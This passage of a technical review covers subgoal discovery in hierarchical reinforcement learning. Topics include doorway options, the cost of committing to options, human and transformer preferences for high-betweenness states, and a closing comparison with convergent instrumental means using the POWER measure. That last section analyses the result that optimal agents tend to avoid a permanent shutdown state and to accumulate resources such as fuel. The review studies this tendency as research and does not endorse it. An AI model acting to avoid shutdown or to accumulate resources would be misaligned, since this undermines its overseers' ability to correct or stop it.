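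Jong and colleagues also questioned how much options had contributed to earlier successes. In most discovery experiments, the agent trains its new options by experience replay, which can speed up learning on its own. In their test, an agent that added doorway options after 20 attempts improved as much as one that added no options and spent the same number of replay updates on its main value function. McGovern and Barto had also matched the number of updates, but their agent with options beat one that replayed states from all over the grid. Jong and colleagues object that concentrating a fixed amount of replay near a subgoal makes sense only if computation is scarce, whereas these experiments usually measure how much experience an agent needs. But they tested only a single task, and McGovern and Barto found the largest benefit of options after the goal had moved.

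Another experiment used *optimistic initialisation*, in which the agent starts with value estimates at least as high as the true values. When a result falls short of an estimate, the agent lowers that estimate and moves on to choices it has tried less often. This stopped the options from trapping the agent near doorways, but agents with options now learned no faster than agents without them, even when one option led straight to the goal. The agent still had to try every inferior move in every state often enough to rule it out, and having an extra choice didn't reduce that work.

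Restricting the agent's choice of moves did speed up learning. Jong and colleagues allowed one agent only doorway options outside the goal room and only single moves inside it. The agent learned very quickly because it had to make decisions in fewer than 30 states instead of 104. They point out that an agent discovering its own options would normally have to explore the other three rooms before it knew that it could skip their details. The saving is therefore more plausible on later tasks than on the one where the agent discovers its options.

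### The cost of finishing what was started

An agent that has started a doorway option usually follows it to the end, so if a random slip carries it next to the goal, it may walk past. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, divide the loss from this commitment into two parts. The *execution loss* comes from finishing each option even when another has become better. The *policy loss* comes from learning which options to choose on the assumption that the agent will always finish them.

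They give a small grid in which each step has a reward of −1, so the return is minus the expected number of steps to the goal:

| | Must finish each option | May switch at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learned for finishing options | −12 | −11 |
| Policy learned for switching | −14 | −8 |

An agent that has to finish every option it starts, both while learning and while acting, takes 12 steps. Letting it switch options partway through while acting reduces this to 11, and also training it to use switching reduces it to 8. But a policy trained for switching does worst of all if the agent has to finish its options, because it picks options that are good for only the next step or two.

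Liu and Jing prove that, in a hierarchy with one layer of options, letting the agent switch options at every step never lowers the return of a policy that was optimal when the agent had to finish each option. With more layers, switching can lower the return, because a lower layer may be pursuing its own pseudo-reward when a higher layer interrupts it.

The four-room experiments added two kinds of randomness. In one, a third of attempted moves took the agent to a random neighbouring cell. In the other, a third took it to a random cell anywhere in the grid, and the remaining moves could still slip to a neighbouring cell. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal after roughly 900 to 1,000 training attempts.

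| Randomness | Number of options | Had to finish options | Same policies, free to switch | Trained for switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 4 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slips | 8 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Jumps across the grid | 4 | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Jumps across the grid | 8 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

In all four cases, most of the improvement came from training the agent for switching. The gaps also reflect how well each agent had learned by that point, so they don't measure the difference between two perfect policies. These agents learned their options from the task's reward and had no doorway subgoals, so the experiment measures the performance lost to commitment in general.

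Committing to an option still helped exploration. The agents in the last column finished each option while gathering experience, but updated their values as if they could switch at any step. Agents that did switch at every step from the start learned less effectively in the settings that Liu and Jing highlight. An agent can therefore follow a doorway option to the end while it is exploring, and leave the same option early once it knows the task.

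### Keeping the task's reward on the way to a subgoal

Switching away from an option can't help much if the option takes a bad route from its first step. A pseudo-reward of −1 per step trains an agent to take the shortest path to the doorway, even if that path crosses states with large penalties. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the task's own reward while the option runs and add a bonus for stopping at the subgoal. The option maximises the expected value of

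$$R_1+\gamma R_2+\dots+\gamma^{K-1}R_K+\gamma^{K-1}z(S_K),$$

where *K* is the step on which it stops and *z* is the *stopping value* of the state it reaches. For most states, *z* is just the agent's current estimate of the state's value on the main task. For the doorway, *z* is a number set by the researcher, such as 1, which is usually higher than the current estimate. The option therefore tends towards the doorway but can stop elsewhere if that is worth more. In the experiments, some options ended at the goal when the agent started close to it.

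The bonus must make the subtask different from the main task, because if *z* equalled the estimated value everywhere, the agent would just learn the main task again. Sutton and colleagues also argue that a subgoal is worth having only if its value is sometimes high and sometimes low. A doorway qualifies when the goal moves between rooms, since the agent can learn the option in advance and use it whenever the goal is on the far side. If the doorway's value never changed, the agent could learn it once and wouldn't need to plan with it again.

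Their first test had two rooms, with a field of penalties between the start and the doorway. Each step into the field gave −1, reaching the goal gave +1, and γ was 0.99. The best route went around the field, for a discounted return of about 0.84. Both options led to the doorway, but the shortest-path option went through the field and the reward-respecting option went around it. The researchers gave a planner learned models of the four moves and one of these options, then counted how many look-aheads it needed to estimate the start state's value accurately. The reward-respecting option made planning much faster. The shortest-path option made it slower than planning with single moves alone, because the planner had to evaluate a fifth choice in every state and that choice was rarely part of a good route.

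The larger the bonus, the less the option avoids penalties. With γ at 0.99, each step of delay reduces the bonus's discounted value by about 1%. If the bonus is 1, each step loses about 0.01, so a long detour is worth taking to avoid a single penalty of 1. If the bonus is 100, each extra step loses about as much as a step through the field. Sutton and colleagues found that the option took the shortest path with a bonus of 100 and behaved in between with a bonus of 10. A bonus of 0.1 sped up planning at first but slowed it later.

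The larger test used four rooms, unreliable moves and another field of penalties. It compared four reward-respecting options with four shortest-path options to the same doorways, the first four eigenoptions, and four options from the option-critic, which learns them directly from the task's reward without choosing subgoals. Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by the shortest-path options, the eigenoptions and the option-critic options. Planning with single moves was slower at first than with eigenoptions but later overtook it, and its final estimated value was slightly higher than all the others. Sutton and colleagues caution that this difference may not be meaningful, because some of the estimated values they plotted were higher than any policy could achieve.

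The comparison between the two kinds of doorway option is the most informative, since only the route differed. The comparison with eigenoptions is harder to interpret. Machado and colleagues had found that a few eigenoptions could hurt exploration and that 64 worked best, so four may be too few to show what they can do, although that result was for exploration, not planning. The option-critic's options did badly because the agent had learned good behaviour only in states it usually visited, while the planner sampled states from the whole grid.

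The detour is the right choice only as long as later tasks keep the same penalties, as with the gaps between dark squares in Şimşek and Barto's grid.

### No general guarantee

There is still no general result on how much an agent gains by using bottlenecks as subgoals. Klissarov and colleagues write that the link from bottlenecks to higher reward or faster planning is generally not well understood, though they name the work by Solway and colleagues as a notable exception. Solway and colleagues prove what the best-scoring set of subgoals achieves, but their evidence that this set lies at bottlenecks comes from observing particular graphs. They don't show how far a bottleneck method could fall short of that set.

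In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) criticise methods based on betweenness, successful trajectories and shared policy fragments on the same grounds, that none of them optimises a precise measure of performance. Their own measure is the number of value-iteration passes a planner needs before its values are accurate in every state, and they seek the smallest set of options that keeps this number below a limit.

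When there is only one goal, whether a subgoal speeds up learning has little to do with whether it is a bottleneck. Suppose a corridor has twelve cells, numbered from the goal, which lies just beyond the first. With single moves, accurate values spread one cell per pass, so planning takes twelve passes. An option that runs from the seventh cell to the goal gives that cell an accurate value on the first pass. Values then spread from the seventh cell to those behind it while they also spread through the first six, and planning takes six passes. With two such options, from the fifth and ninth cells, it takes four. All these options end at the goal, so they are useless if the goal moves to the other end of the corridor. If there is no restriction on what an option can do, the best one is the complete solution to the task. A doorway becomes a better place for an option to end only when the agent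 has to reach several goals beyond it.

Jinnai and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of options is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the environment grows. This holds even when the outcome of every move is certain, and also when the aim is to reduce the average number of passes over a distribution of tasks. When moves are certain, their approximate method finds a set with at most roughly log *n* times as many options as the smallest one, where *n* is the size of the problem. But running it takes more computation than solving the original task, so it is useful for checking how close other methods come to the smallest set.

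*Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) proposes an objective based on how many options, including single moves, a good policy executes before it finishes. If every option's outcome is deterministic, value iteration finds the policy in exactly that many passes. The trip between the far corners of the two rooms takes 14 single moves, but 8 decisions if the first is the doorway option. For a goal in the room where the agent starts, the doorway option leaves the number of decisions unchanged but makes each pass slower, because the planner has another choice to check. Any guarantee about how doorway options affect planning speed would therefore need an assumption about how often tasks cross between rooms.

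## Do people and neural networks favour the same states without a subgoal-finding algorithm?

Most large neural networks that act as agents have no built-in method for finding subgoals, such as cuts, betweenness or eigenoptions. Their developers train them to predict text or actions, and often then use reinforcement learning on whole tasks. Doorways matter for these networks only if this ordinary training leads them to favour doorways. People are a useful first case because nobody gave them a subgoal-finding algorithm either, and psychologists can ask them which subgoals they use.

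### Where people put the bus stop

Solway and colleagues followed their mathematical account of good subgoals with four experiments on people from the Princeton community. In the first, forty participants learned the layout of an imaginary town with ten locations, split into two halves joined by a single link. They never saw a map. For 40 to 55 minutes, a computer highlighted one location at a time and they had to pick out its neighbours. Every location had exactly three neighbours and came up about equally often, so the two ends of the link, the bottlenecks, differed from the other locations only in their position in the network. The researchers then told participants to expect deliveries between random locations and asked where they wanted a bus stop that they could jump to from anywhere. After adjusting for there being two bottlenecks and eight other locations, participants chose a bottleneck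 first 4.4 times as often as a non-bottleneck.

A good bus stop is close to everywhere, so the result shows that people could work out the middle of the town from pieces of local information, but not that they would plan a route through it. Two more experiments tested planning, in a town of 19 locations where one central location linked the halves. These participants did sometimes see a map, because the question was how they would use a bottleneck. Ten people had to click on all the locations along a shortest route, in any order, and they tended to click on the bottleneck first. They also tended to choose the bottleneck when they had to name just one location on the route. Another 21 people judged whether a given location lay on the way from one place to another. They were right 98% of the time, and they answered faster about the bottleneck than about the locations next to it.

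The fourth experiment used the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, which Solway and colleagues' score divides into regions according to the position of the largest disk. Some problems had two solutions of equal length, so saving moves can't explain a preference for either. One solution moved the largest disk once, crossing between regions once, and the other moved it twice. Of 35 people, 17 chose the first more often and 7 chose the second more often.

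These studies were small, and each layout had a bottleneck that almost any theory of subgoals would identify. They show that people notice bottlenecks, but not which theory best describes what people notice.

### Route length against planning effort

In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) set out to distinguish between the theories. Their own theory is that people weigh the length of a route against the effort of planning it. For example, someone going from work to the post office might head first for a familiar café, even one slightly out of the way, because the rest of the route is easy to plan from there.

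To make this exact, Correa and colleagues score each leg of a journey, from a state *s* to a subgoal *z*, as

$$R(s,z)=-E[\,\text{path length}+\text{search time}\,],$$

where search time is the number of steps a planning algorithm takes to find the path. The planner chooses the sequence of subgoals with the highest total score on the way to the goal *g*, or goes straight to *g* if that scores higher. If *V*(*s*, *g*; *Z*) is that total when the planner has the set of subgoals *Z* to choose from, the value of the set is the average over all the tasks the person may face:

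$$V(Z)=\sum_{s,g}p(s,g)\,V(s,g;Z).$$

A planner that uses breadth-first search examines every cell one step away, then every cell two steps away, and so on. In a large open grid, 221 cells lie within ten steps of the start, so finding a goal ten steps away can mean examining all of them. Only 61 cells lie within five steps, so planning to the midpoint and then from there to the goal means examining at most 122. Even a subgoal off the direct route can be worth using. If it is six steps from both the start and the goal, the route grows from 10 steps to 12, but the two searches together examine at most 170 cells.

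In this example the subgoal saves effort on a single task, whereas Solway and colleagues' score favours a subgoal because several tasks can reuse the route to it. The saving also depends on how the planner searches. If the planner wanders at random until it hits the target, aiming for a subgoal first never shortens the expected search, and lengthens it unless every route to the goal passes through the subgoal.

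Correa and colleagues compared the theories on all 11,117 connected graphs with eight states. One version of their theory uses iterative deepening, a search that tries all routes of one step, then all routes of up to two steps, and so on, storing only the current route. This version favoured much the same states as betweenness, although the researchers know of no proof that the two should agree.

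They then tested people on 30 graphs, sampled at random from the 1,676 that suited the experiment. Of the 952 people who finished, the analysis included the 806 who had learned to navigate efficiently. Each person learned one graph. Its states appeared as icons at random positions around a circle, so distance on the screen was unrelated to distance in the graph. During a trip, participants could see only the links from their current state. Afterwards, they said where they would set a subgoal on each of ten routes, and which location they would choose for instant teleportation. The table shows how much each theory improved on the assumption that people choose at random. Higher numbers are better, but only numbers in the same column are comparable.

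| Predictor | Subgoal on a given route | Teleport location |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 | 307 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 55 |
| Solway and colleagues' score | 3,930 | 114 |
| Visit counts | 3,223 | 103 |
| Number of neighbours | 2,534 | 116 |
| Normalised cut of the whole graph | 1,504 | 1 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 40 |

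Betweenness came first on both questions. Solway and colleagues' method may have been at a disadvantage because it divides a graph into regions, so Correa and colleagues had to decide which states on the borders counted as subgoals.

Correa and colleagues used visit counts to test a simpler explanation. States with high betweenness lie on many routes, so people might just name the places they have visited most often. To separate the two explanations, the researchers alternated 30 longer trips with 30 one-step trips chosen to add visits to less popular states. Betweenness predicted people's choices much better than visit counts did.

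The on-screen instructions suggested that setting subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about whether they choose any without a prompt. The subgoals people named were also only modestly related to the routes they had taken. When several routes were equally short, the one a person took was consistent with the subgoal they later named in 75.4% of cases, compared with 70.5% if they had picked among those routes at random.

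It is also unclear how people arrive at these choices. Calculating betweenness exactly requires finding every shortest path between every pair of states, and Correa and colleagues doubt that their participants did this.

### Networks that learn only shortest paths

In *Learning to Decompose*, Li and McClelland (2025) tested whether the preference could come from practice. They trained small *transformers*, the type of neural network used in current language models, to list the states on a shortest path between a given start and goal. One set of networks learned the 30 eight-state graphs from Correa and colleagues' experiment, and another learned 50 random 15-state graphs. The training included no explicit reference to subgoals or betweenness.

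The researchers trained the networks on three-quarters of the start–goal pairs and tested them on longer routes from the remaining quarter. The main version had two layers and wrote out each path one state at a time, from start to goal. It got 80% of the test paths completely right. A one-layer version, which filled in the missing states by making its most confident predictions first, got 98% right, although it had the advantage of being given the number of missing states.

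The important test cases were pairs with several equally short routes. Each time such a pair came up in training, Li and McClelland picked one of its routes at random, so the training answers for that pair favoured no route. The trained networks still chose the route with the highest average betweenness more often than chance. The effect was small, partly because routes through high-betweenness states often also pass through states with many neighbours, but it appeared in every training run.

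The likely reason is that the network uses the same weights for every problem in a graph. Suppose two equally short routes lead from *s* to *g*, one through a hub and the other through a state that few other solutions use. The hub is part of the solutions to many other problems, so training on those problems makes the network more likely to route through it for a start-goal pair it has never seen.

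That expectation was strongest early in training. The preference for high-betweenness routes rose sharply, then gradually declined and levelled off clearly above chance. The problems the networks learned first and solved most accurately were those whose solutions could pass through the graph's busiest state. On other problems, the same preference led the networks to insert busy states into routes where they didn't belong. Further training corrected many of these errors as the preference weakened. Li and McClelland predict that people's preference for high-betweenness subgoals should also weaken as they get to know a place well, which would be easy to test.

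These networks had a separate code for each graph, so they could have memorised each graph's busy states. Li and McClelland therefore trained new networks whose input included a list of the graph's links. The one that wrote paths from start to goal solved over 60% of the longer problems in graphs it had never seen, while the fill-in one solved fewer than 20%. The path-writing network still preferred high-betweenness routes, so the preference does not depend on memorising one layout. It is not specific to transformers either, because the LSTM, an older type of network, also developed it on the original task, although with lower accuracy than the transformers.

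### Which kind of frequency matters

The hub appears in many training answers, so a network may simply have learned to repeat common states. To check, Li and McClelland added filler problems that evened out how often each state appeared in training. They could run this control only on the networks that generate paths from start to goal, and those networks still favoured high-betweenness routes.

This rules out total exposure as the whole explanation, but how often a state appears in the middle of a route could still be responsible. Most of the fillers were one-step paths, which have nothing between the start and the goal. Suppose the hub appears 40 times in the training paths and the side street 10 times. Adding 30 one-step problems that start or end at the side street makes the totals equal, but it doesn't make the side street any more common in the middle of a route. Li and McClelland suggest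 that the fillers also had so little influence because the network receives the start and goal as input, which leaves it less to work out in a one-step problem than in a long one. Over many tasks, the number of times a state appears partway along shortest paths approaches its betweenness, as with Stolle and Precup's visit counts. Correa and colleagues' one-step trips have the same limitation, so their participants might also have been keeping track of the places they passed through on longer journeys.

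The preference disappeared when Li and McClelland trained networks on random walks between the same kinds of start and goal. These networks learned which moves were possible and sometimes produced a shortest path, but they didn't favour the high-betweenness shortest paths. Networks trained on paths that visit every state exactly once showed no preference either.

Frequency again offers an explanation. A long random walk visits each state in proportion to its number of neighbours, and a path that visits every state once gives them all the same frequency. Only efficient routes make states with high betweenness stand out. Şimşek and Barto's incremental method can still find those states from random moves because it computes the shortest paths itself, but a network that only imitates random moves doesn't need to compute them.

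### Preferring a route without planning through it

Choosing a route through a hub is weaker evidence than setting the hub as a subgoal, because an agent in the two rooms that simply moves towards higher-value states will pass through the doorway without representing it as a subgoal.

The fill-in transformers offered a way to look for subgoals directly, because they could complete the states of a path in any order. Solway and colleagues' participants seemed to plan the busy states first, but in the 15-state graphs the transformers tended to fill in the quiet states early or late and the busy ones in between. Only about one prediction in ten jumped to a state that wasn't next to the one predicted before it.

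Li and McClelland found a partial explanation by adding up the probability that the networks gave each state across all the blanks. Busy states had higher totals from the outset. The networks may have given the hub a high probability of being on the path but spread it over several positions, and so filled in another state first. The networks that worked from start to goal also showed no clear sign of planning through the hub. Their internal activity encoded the goal throughout, but held only limited information about the states one or two steps beyond the next one.

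### Multi-step behaviours inside a sequence model

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) found clearer signs of subgoals in networks that learned by imitation. They recorded expert agents visiting coloured places in a set order, in a grid and in a physics simulation of a four-legged robot. They then trained networks to predict each expert's next action and observation. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the place the expert was heading to.

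In the grid, a simple classifier could nevertheless read the expert's current subgoal from the network's internal activity, and its accuracy improved as the expert's movements gave more away. The researchers could also steer the network. For each subgoal, they trained a matrix *U* that changes the activity *e* at a chosen layer:

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue.$$

This worked best around the middle of the network. Switching on the right matrices in the right order let the agent complete sequences that were longer than those it had seen in training and in new orders.

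Training those matrices required labels. Kobayashi and colleagues then built a second network, a *metacontroller*, that learned to produce such matrices from unlabelled recordings. It works from a code *z*, which it updates at each step by

$$z_t=\beta_t\,\tilde z_t+(1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1},$$

where *z̃* is a newly proposed code and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is near 0, the current behaviour continues, and if it is near 1, a new one begins. After training, β stayed close to 0 most of the time and jumped at almost exactly the moments when the expert had moved on to another subgoal. Each code therefore worked much like an option's policy, and β like its stopping rule.

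These behaviours made a hard task learnable. The agent received one reward, and only if it completed an entire sequence. The pretrained network, choosing one action at a time, succeeded about once in a million attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress in a million episodes. Reinforcement learning that chose among codes reached a high success rate, although this comparison leaves out the training that the metacontroller needed.

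The method worked only if the researchers first trained the prediction network and then left it unchanged. When they trained the network and the metacontroller together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the very start of each sequence. This supports the view that ordinary prediction had already organised the network's activity around subgoals, but turning those subgoals into reusable behaviours took an algorithm designed to find them.

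The subgoals came from the task. The experts had to visit the coloured places, whether or not those places connected different parts of the map. A network that predicts purposeful behaviour can evidently recover the goals behind it, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would identify a bottleneck that nobody was aiming for. Kobayashi and colleagues also warn that their advantage over other methods comes from a controlled setting.

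### From fifteen states to a language model

There is less direct evidence on language-model agents. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* describes how language models develop a division between high-level planning and low-level execution as they learn to reason through reinforcement learning. At first, the models mainly have to get individual steps right, and later they improve mainly through better strategy. This hierarchy forms without a subgoal-finding algorithm, but its levels are kinds of reasoning, so it is weak evidence about which states a model would favour on a map.

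Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did use maps. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, walk to a goal on a grid drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up that key in 67.3% of attempts. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key.

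A key that opens nothing is not a bottleneck, and the layout gives no reason to collect it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in games, and didn't always suppress the association when the task made it irrelevant. This resembles the mistakes of Li and McClelland's half-trained networks, which inserted busy states into routes where they didn't belong. But those small networks learned their habit from other problems in the same graph, whereas the language model probably learned its habit elsewhere.

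Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans in the model's internal activity. After the model had finished reasoning, a small decoder could predict its next move about 66% of the time. The decoder recovered the first five moves exactly in only about 7% of cases, and only from activity recorded before the reasoning began. That is well above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but weak evidence that the model had settled on a distant subgoal.

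The best reason to expect the small-graph results to hold for large models is that they seem to depend more on the training data than on the network. The preference appeared in several network designs and on unfamiliar graphs, and it vanished when the training routes were no longer efficient. If the same holds at scale, a large model should favour whatever recurs in the middle of many good solutions in its training data. For a model trained on human text and code, these would be the states with the highest betweenness when each route is weighted by how often it appears in the data. They need not be the bottlenecks of the environment in which the model later acts.

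Li and McClelland's results may not carry over to large models trained on real data. Their networks saw only correct shortest paths, spread evenly over start–goal pairs, in graphs where every state had its own label, and real data are messier. They cite earlier work on transformers trained on New York taxi journeys, whose predictions could imply incoherent street maps. The effect they found was also small and faded with practice, so in a domain that a large model has mastered, it might only affect choices between equally good options.

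Researchers could test this directly with Arghal and colleagues' grid, which has two equal routes. They would remove the key, give the locations meaningless names, and make one route pass through a state that many other tasks in the same layout also need. If a language model still favoured that route, it would be responding to the layout, because neither route length nor associations from its training text could explain the choice.

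## Are discovered subgoals the same as convergent instrumental means?

Discovered subgoals and convergent instrumental means are the same only in some environments, where a bottleneck state that lies on most routes also leaves the agent well placed for most goals. An agent passes through a bottleneck on its way somewhere else, but it tries to keep or accumulate most of the proposed convergent means, such as survival and resources.

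### The case for yes

Discovered subgoals and convergent instrumental means both concern what helps an agent before anyone knows its goal. Şimşek and Barto proposed weighting betweenness by a probability distribution over the reward functions the agent might face. If that distribution covered every possible reward function, the highest-scoring states would seem to be convergent means almost by definition.

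*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes the connection explicitly in its review of earlier work, where it describes Menache and colleagues, who designed Q-Cut, as finding "convergently instrumental bottleneck states". The paper doesn't argue for this description, which slightly overstates how general Q-Cut's subgoals are. Q-Cut looks for the minimum cut between one start and one goal and doesn't average over goals, so its subgoals help with other tasks only if those tasks also cross the cut.

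Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) speculate in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards* that few convergent subgoals are as general as being able to reach many different states later. This ability covers self-preservation, because an agent stuck in a dead state can't reach any others, and resources that some actions require. A doorway also seems to fit, since it leads to a room of further states.

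### Measuring usefulness with POWER

Turner and colleagues turn "useful for many goals" into a number. They draw a reward function *R* at random from a distribution 𝒟, find the best total discounted reward *V*\* that the agent could get from state *s*, and average over the draws:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

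In the simplest case, each reward function gives 1 at a single randomly chosen goal and 0 everywhere else, and the agent can stay at the goal once it arrives. POWER is then an average over the possible goals. A goal that is the current state or one step away contributes 1, a goal *d* steps away contributes γ^(*d*−1), and an unreachable goal contributes 0.

Suppose the agent reaches a one-way fork, where the left branch leads to one end state and the right branch to three. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the goal. Going right is best for 3/4 of the goals, so the first state on the right lies on 3/4 of successful paths. Its POWER is also 3/4, compared with 1/4 for the first state on the left. A method that counted visits over many tasks would choose the first state on the right as a subgoal, and that state would also be a convergent means for this set of goals.

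The main theorem in Turner and colleagues' paper generalises the fork. It applies to agents that maximise their long-run average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. Such an agent eventually settles into a pattern, such as staying in one state or going round a loop. Let *A* and *B* be two sets of long-run patterns that are available from the agent's current state. The theorem has two conditions:

- *A* contains a copy of *B*, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns every pattern in *B* into one in *A*.
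- The patterns in *A* and *B* share no states with any other available pattern that could be uniquely best for some reward function.

The best pattern then tends to be in *A*, meaning that for any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among the states favour *A* as favour *B*. If *A* also has a pattern outside the copy that could be uniquely best, then for at least one reward function, more reassignments favour *A* than favour *B*.

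At the fork, *A* is the set of three end states and *B* is the single one. If one end state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, three of the four possible placements favour going right and one favours going left. If one end state has 0 and the others have 1, only one placement favours going right, and the other three are ties. The theorem covers both cases, so "tends" can describe a strong tendency or a weak one.

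One corollary is that these agents tend not to end up in any one state where they could stay forever. When a model represents shutdown as a state with no exit, an agent that enters it must stay there, so avoiding it is better under most reward functions. The corollary implies less about a doorway, because the agent can pass through without staying.

### Being on the way and being well placed

The worked comparisons from here on are new derivations from the definitions, not published results, except where they name a source.

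Consider again the small graph with two four-state rooms, in which the doorway has the highest betweenness. Let any of the nine states be the goal with equal probability, and let the agent stay wherever it likes. From the doorway, three goals (the doorway itself and its two neighbours) contribute 1 and the other six contribute γ, so its POWER is (3 + 6γ)/9. The same calculation for the other states gives these results:

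| γ | Doorway | State next to the doorway | Other states in the rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.570 | 0.457 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.694 | 0.569 |
| 0.9 | 0.933 | 0.926 | 0.877 |
| Approaching 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

POWER here measures how close a state is to all the possible goals. For a very short-sighted agent, the doorway has the least POWER because it has only two neighbours. It has the most when γ is between 2/3 and 1. At γ = 1, every state has the same POWER, since the agent can reach any goal from anywhere and travel time no longer matters. The doorway's betweenness, which measures how much traffic passes through it, is the same in every row.

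Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. In the pair of five-by-five rooms, no two cells are more than 14 steps apart, so with γ at 0.999 their POWER differs by at most 0.014. A patient agent therefore gains almost nothing from standing in the doorway, even though it has to pass through whenever its goal is in the other room.

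In larger layouts such as grid mazes, the cells with the most POWER depend on the planning horizon. With γ at 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and all junctions score about the same. With γ at 0.99, it peaks at a few cells near the centre of the whole maze. A corridor that joins two halves of a maze may carry most of the traffic, yet for a short-sighted agent it has less POWER than a junction in a rarely visited corner. The peaks for the far-sighted agent are small in absolute terms, because the POWER of adjacent cells can differ by at most 0.01.

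The action that leads to more POWER may not be the best one for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and γ approaches 1. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second action is optimal two-thirds of the time.

These figures come from a simple layout in which the agent can first go to a lounge or a junction. From the lounge, it can stay or continue to the junction, which leads to two end rooms. POWER ranks the lounge first because an agent there can still choose to end up in the lounge or either end room. But going through the lounge is a detour if an end room has the highest reward, which happens two-thirds of the time. Weighted betweenness ranks the junction first because, when these three places are equally likely to be the goal, the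 junction is on the shortest route to both end rooms and the lounge is on the shortest route to neither.

### Survival and resources

Suppose every state in the small two-room graph gets an extra action that switches the agent off for good, and each of the ten states, now including "off", is equally likely to be the goal. As γ approaches 1, "off" has a POWER of 1/10 and every other state has a POWER of 1. The betweenness of "off" is 0 because no route continues past it. The six room states that aren't next to the doorway also have a betweenness of 0, so betweenness does not distinguish permanent shutdown from standing in an ordinary part of a room.

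To stay operational, the agent has to avoid a state, whereas most discovery methods are designed to find states to reach. If an option's subgoal were "be operational", the option would stop immediately, because the agent already meets the condition. The original diverse density formula gives "operational" a score of 0, because the agent is operational at the start of every failed attempt as well as every successful one. An agent can still learn to avoid "off", because that state will have a low value for most tasks, but it learns this through its value function, without discovering a subgoal.

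Resources are also hard to express as states to reach, because they come in amounts. Suppose an agent loads one unit of fuel per step at a depot and then leaves for good. Its goal is equally likely to be any of ten places, which need one to ten units respectively. On the shortest route to each place, the agent loads exactly the fuel it needs. All ten routes therefore include the state of having one unit at the depot, but only one includes the state of having ten units there, so weighted betweenness falls from 1 for the first state to 0.1 for the second.

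An agent that has just left the depot with *f* units can reach *f* of the ten places, so as γ approaches 1, its POWER is *f*/10. POWER rises with the amount of fuel while betweenness falls, so a discovery method would choose the first unit as a subgoal. The usual claim about resources, however, is that more is better. A key in a video game is easier to handle because the agent either has it or doesn't.

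Opening a door is also different from standing in a doorway. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained helper agents to increase another agent's *choice*, measured by the variety of states that agent can reach. In one grid, the other agent could reach its reward only while the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The useful condition there is an open door, which benefits the other agent wherever it is standing. Across three environments, the helpers performed about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better, without being told the other agent's goal.

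### Where the agent needs to know its goal

Another way to find subgoals is to look for places where the agent's next move depends on its goal. Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What Do You Want to do Today?*, introduced *relevant goal information*, the amount of information an agent needs to keep about its goal. Van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Grounding subgoals in information transitions*, used it to find subgoals in a family of tasks with different goals and a fixed transition graph. For each state, they ask how much the agent needs to know about its current goal to choose a suitable action. This is the smallest possible value of

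$$I(G;A\mid s)=\sum_{g,a}p(g,a\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p(a\mid g,s)}{p(a\mid s)},$$

for a policy that still acts well, where *G* is the goal and *A* is the action. The result is in bits.

Suppose a corridor leads to a doorway that opens onto a passage running left and right. The goal is known to be somewhere beyond the doorway. In the corridor, the agent should walk forward whatever its goal is, so it needs 0 bits of information about the goal. If half the goals are to the left and half to the right, it needs 1 bit at the doorway. If three-quarters are on one side, it needs about 0.81 bits.

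Every route to these goals passes through every cell of the corridor, so weighted betweenness gives the corridor cells and the doorway the same score. Relevant goal information singles out the doorway, but this depends on what is behind it. If the doorway led straight into a room, as in the five-by-five grid, every goal in that room would require the same move at the doorway, so the agent would need 0 bits there too.

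Van Dijk and Polani treat states where the agent has to take in new information about its goal as subgoals, and build options around them. Where the agent needs 0 bits of information about its goal, all the goals in the family agree on what to do, so the subgoals mark where that agreement ends. In this example, walking along the corridor serves every goal, and the doorway is where someone who didn't know the goal could no longer predict the agent's next move.

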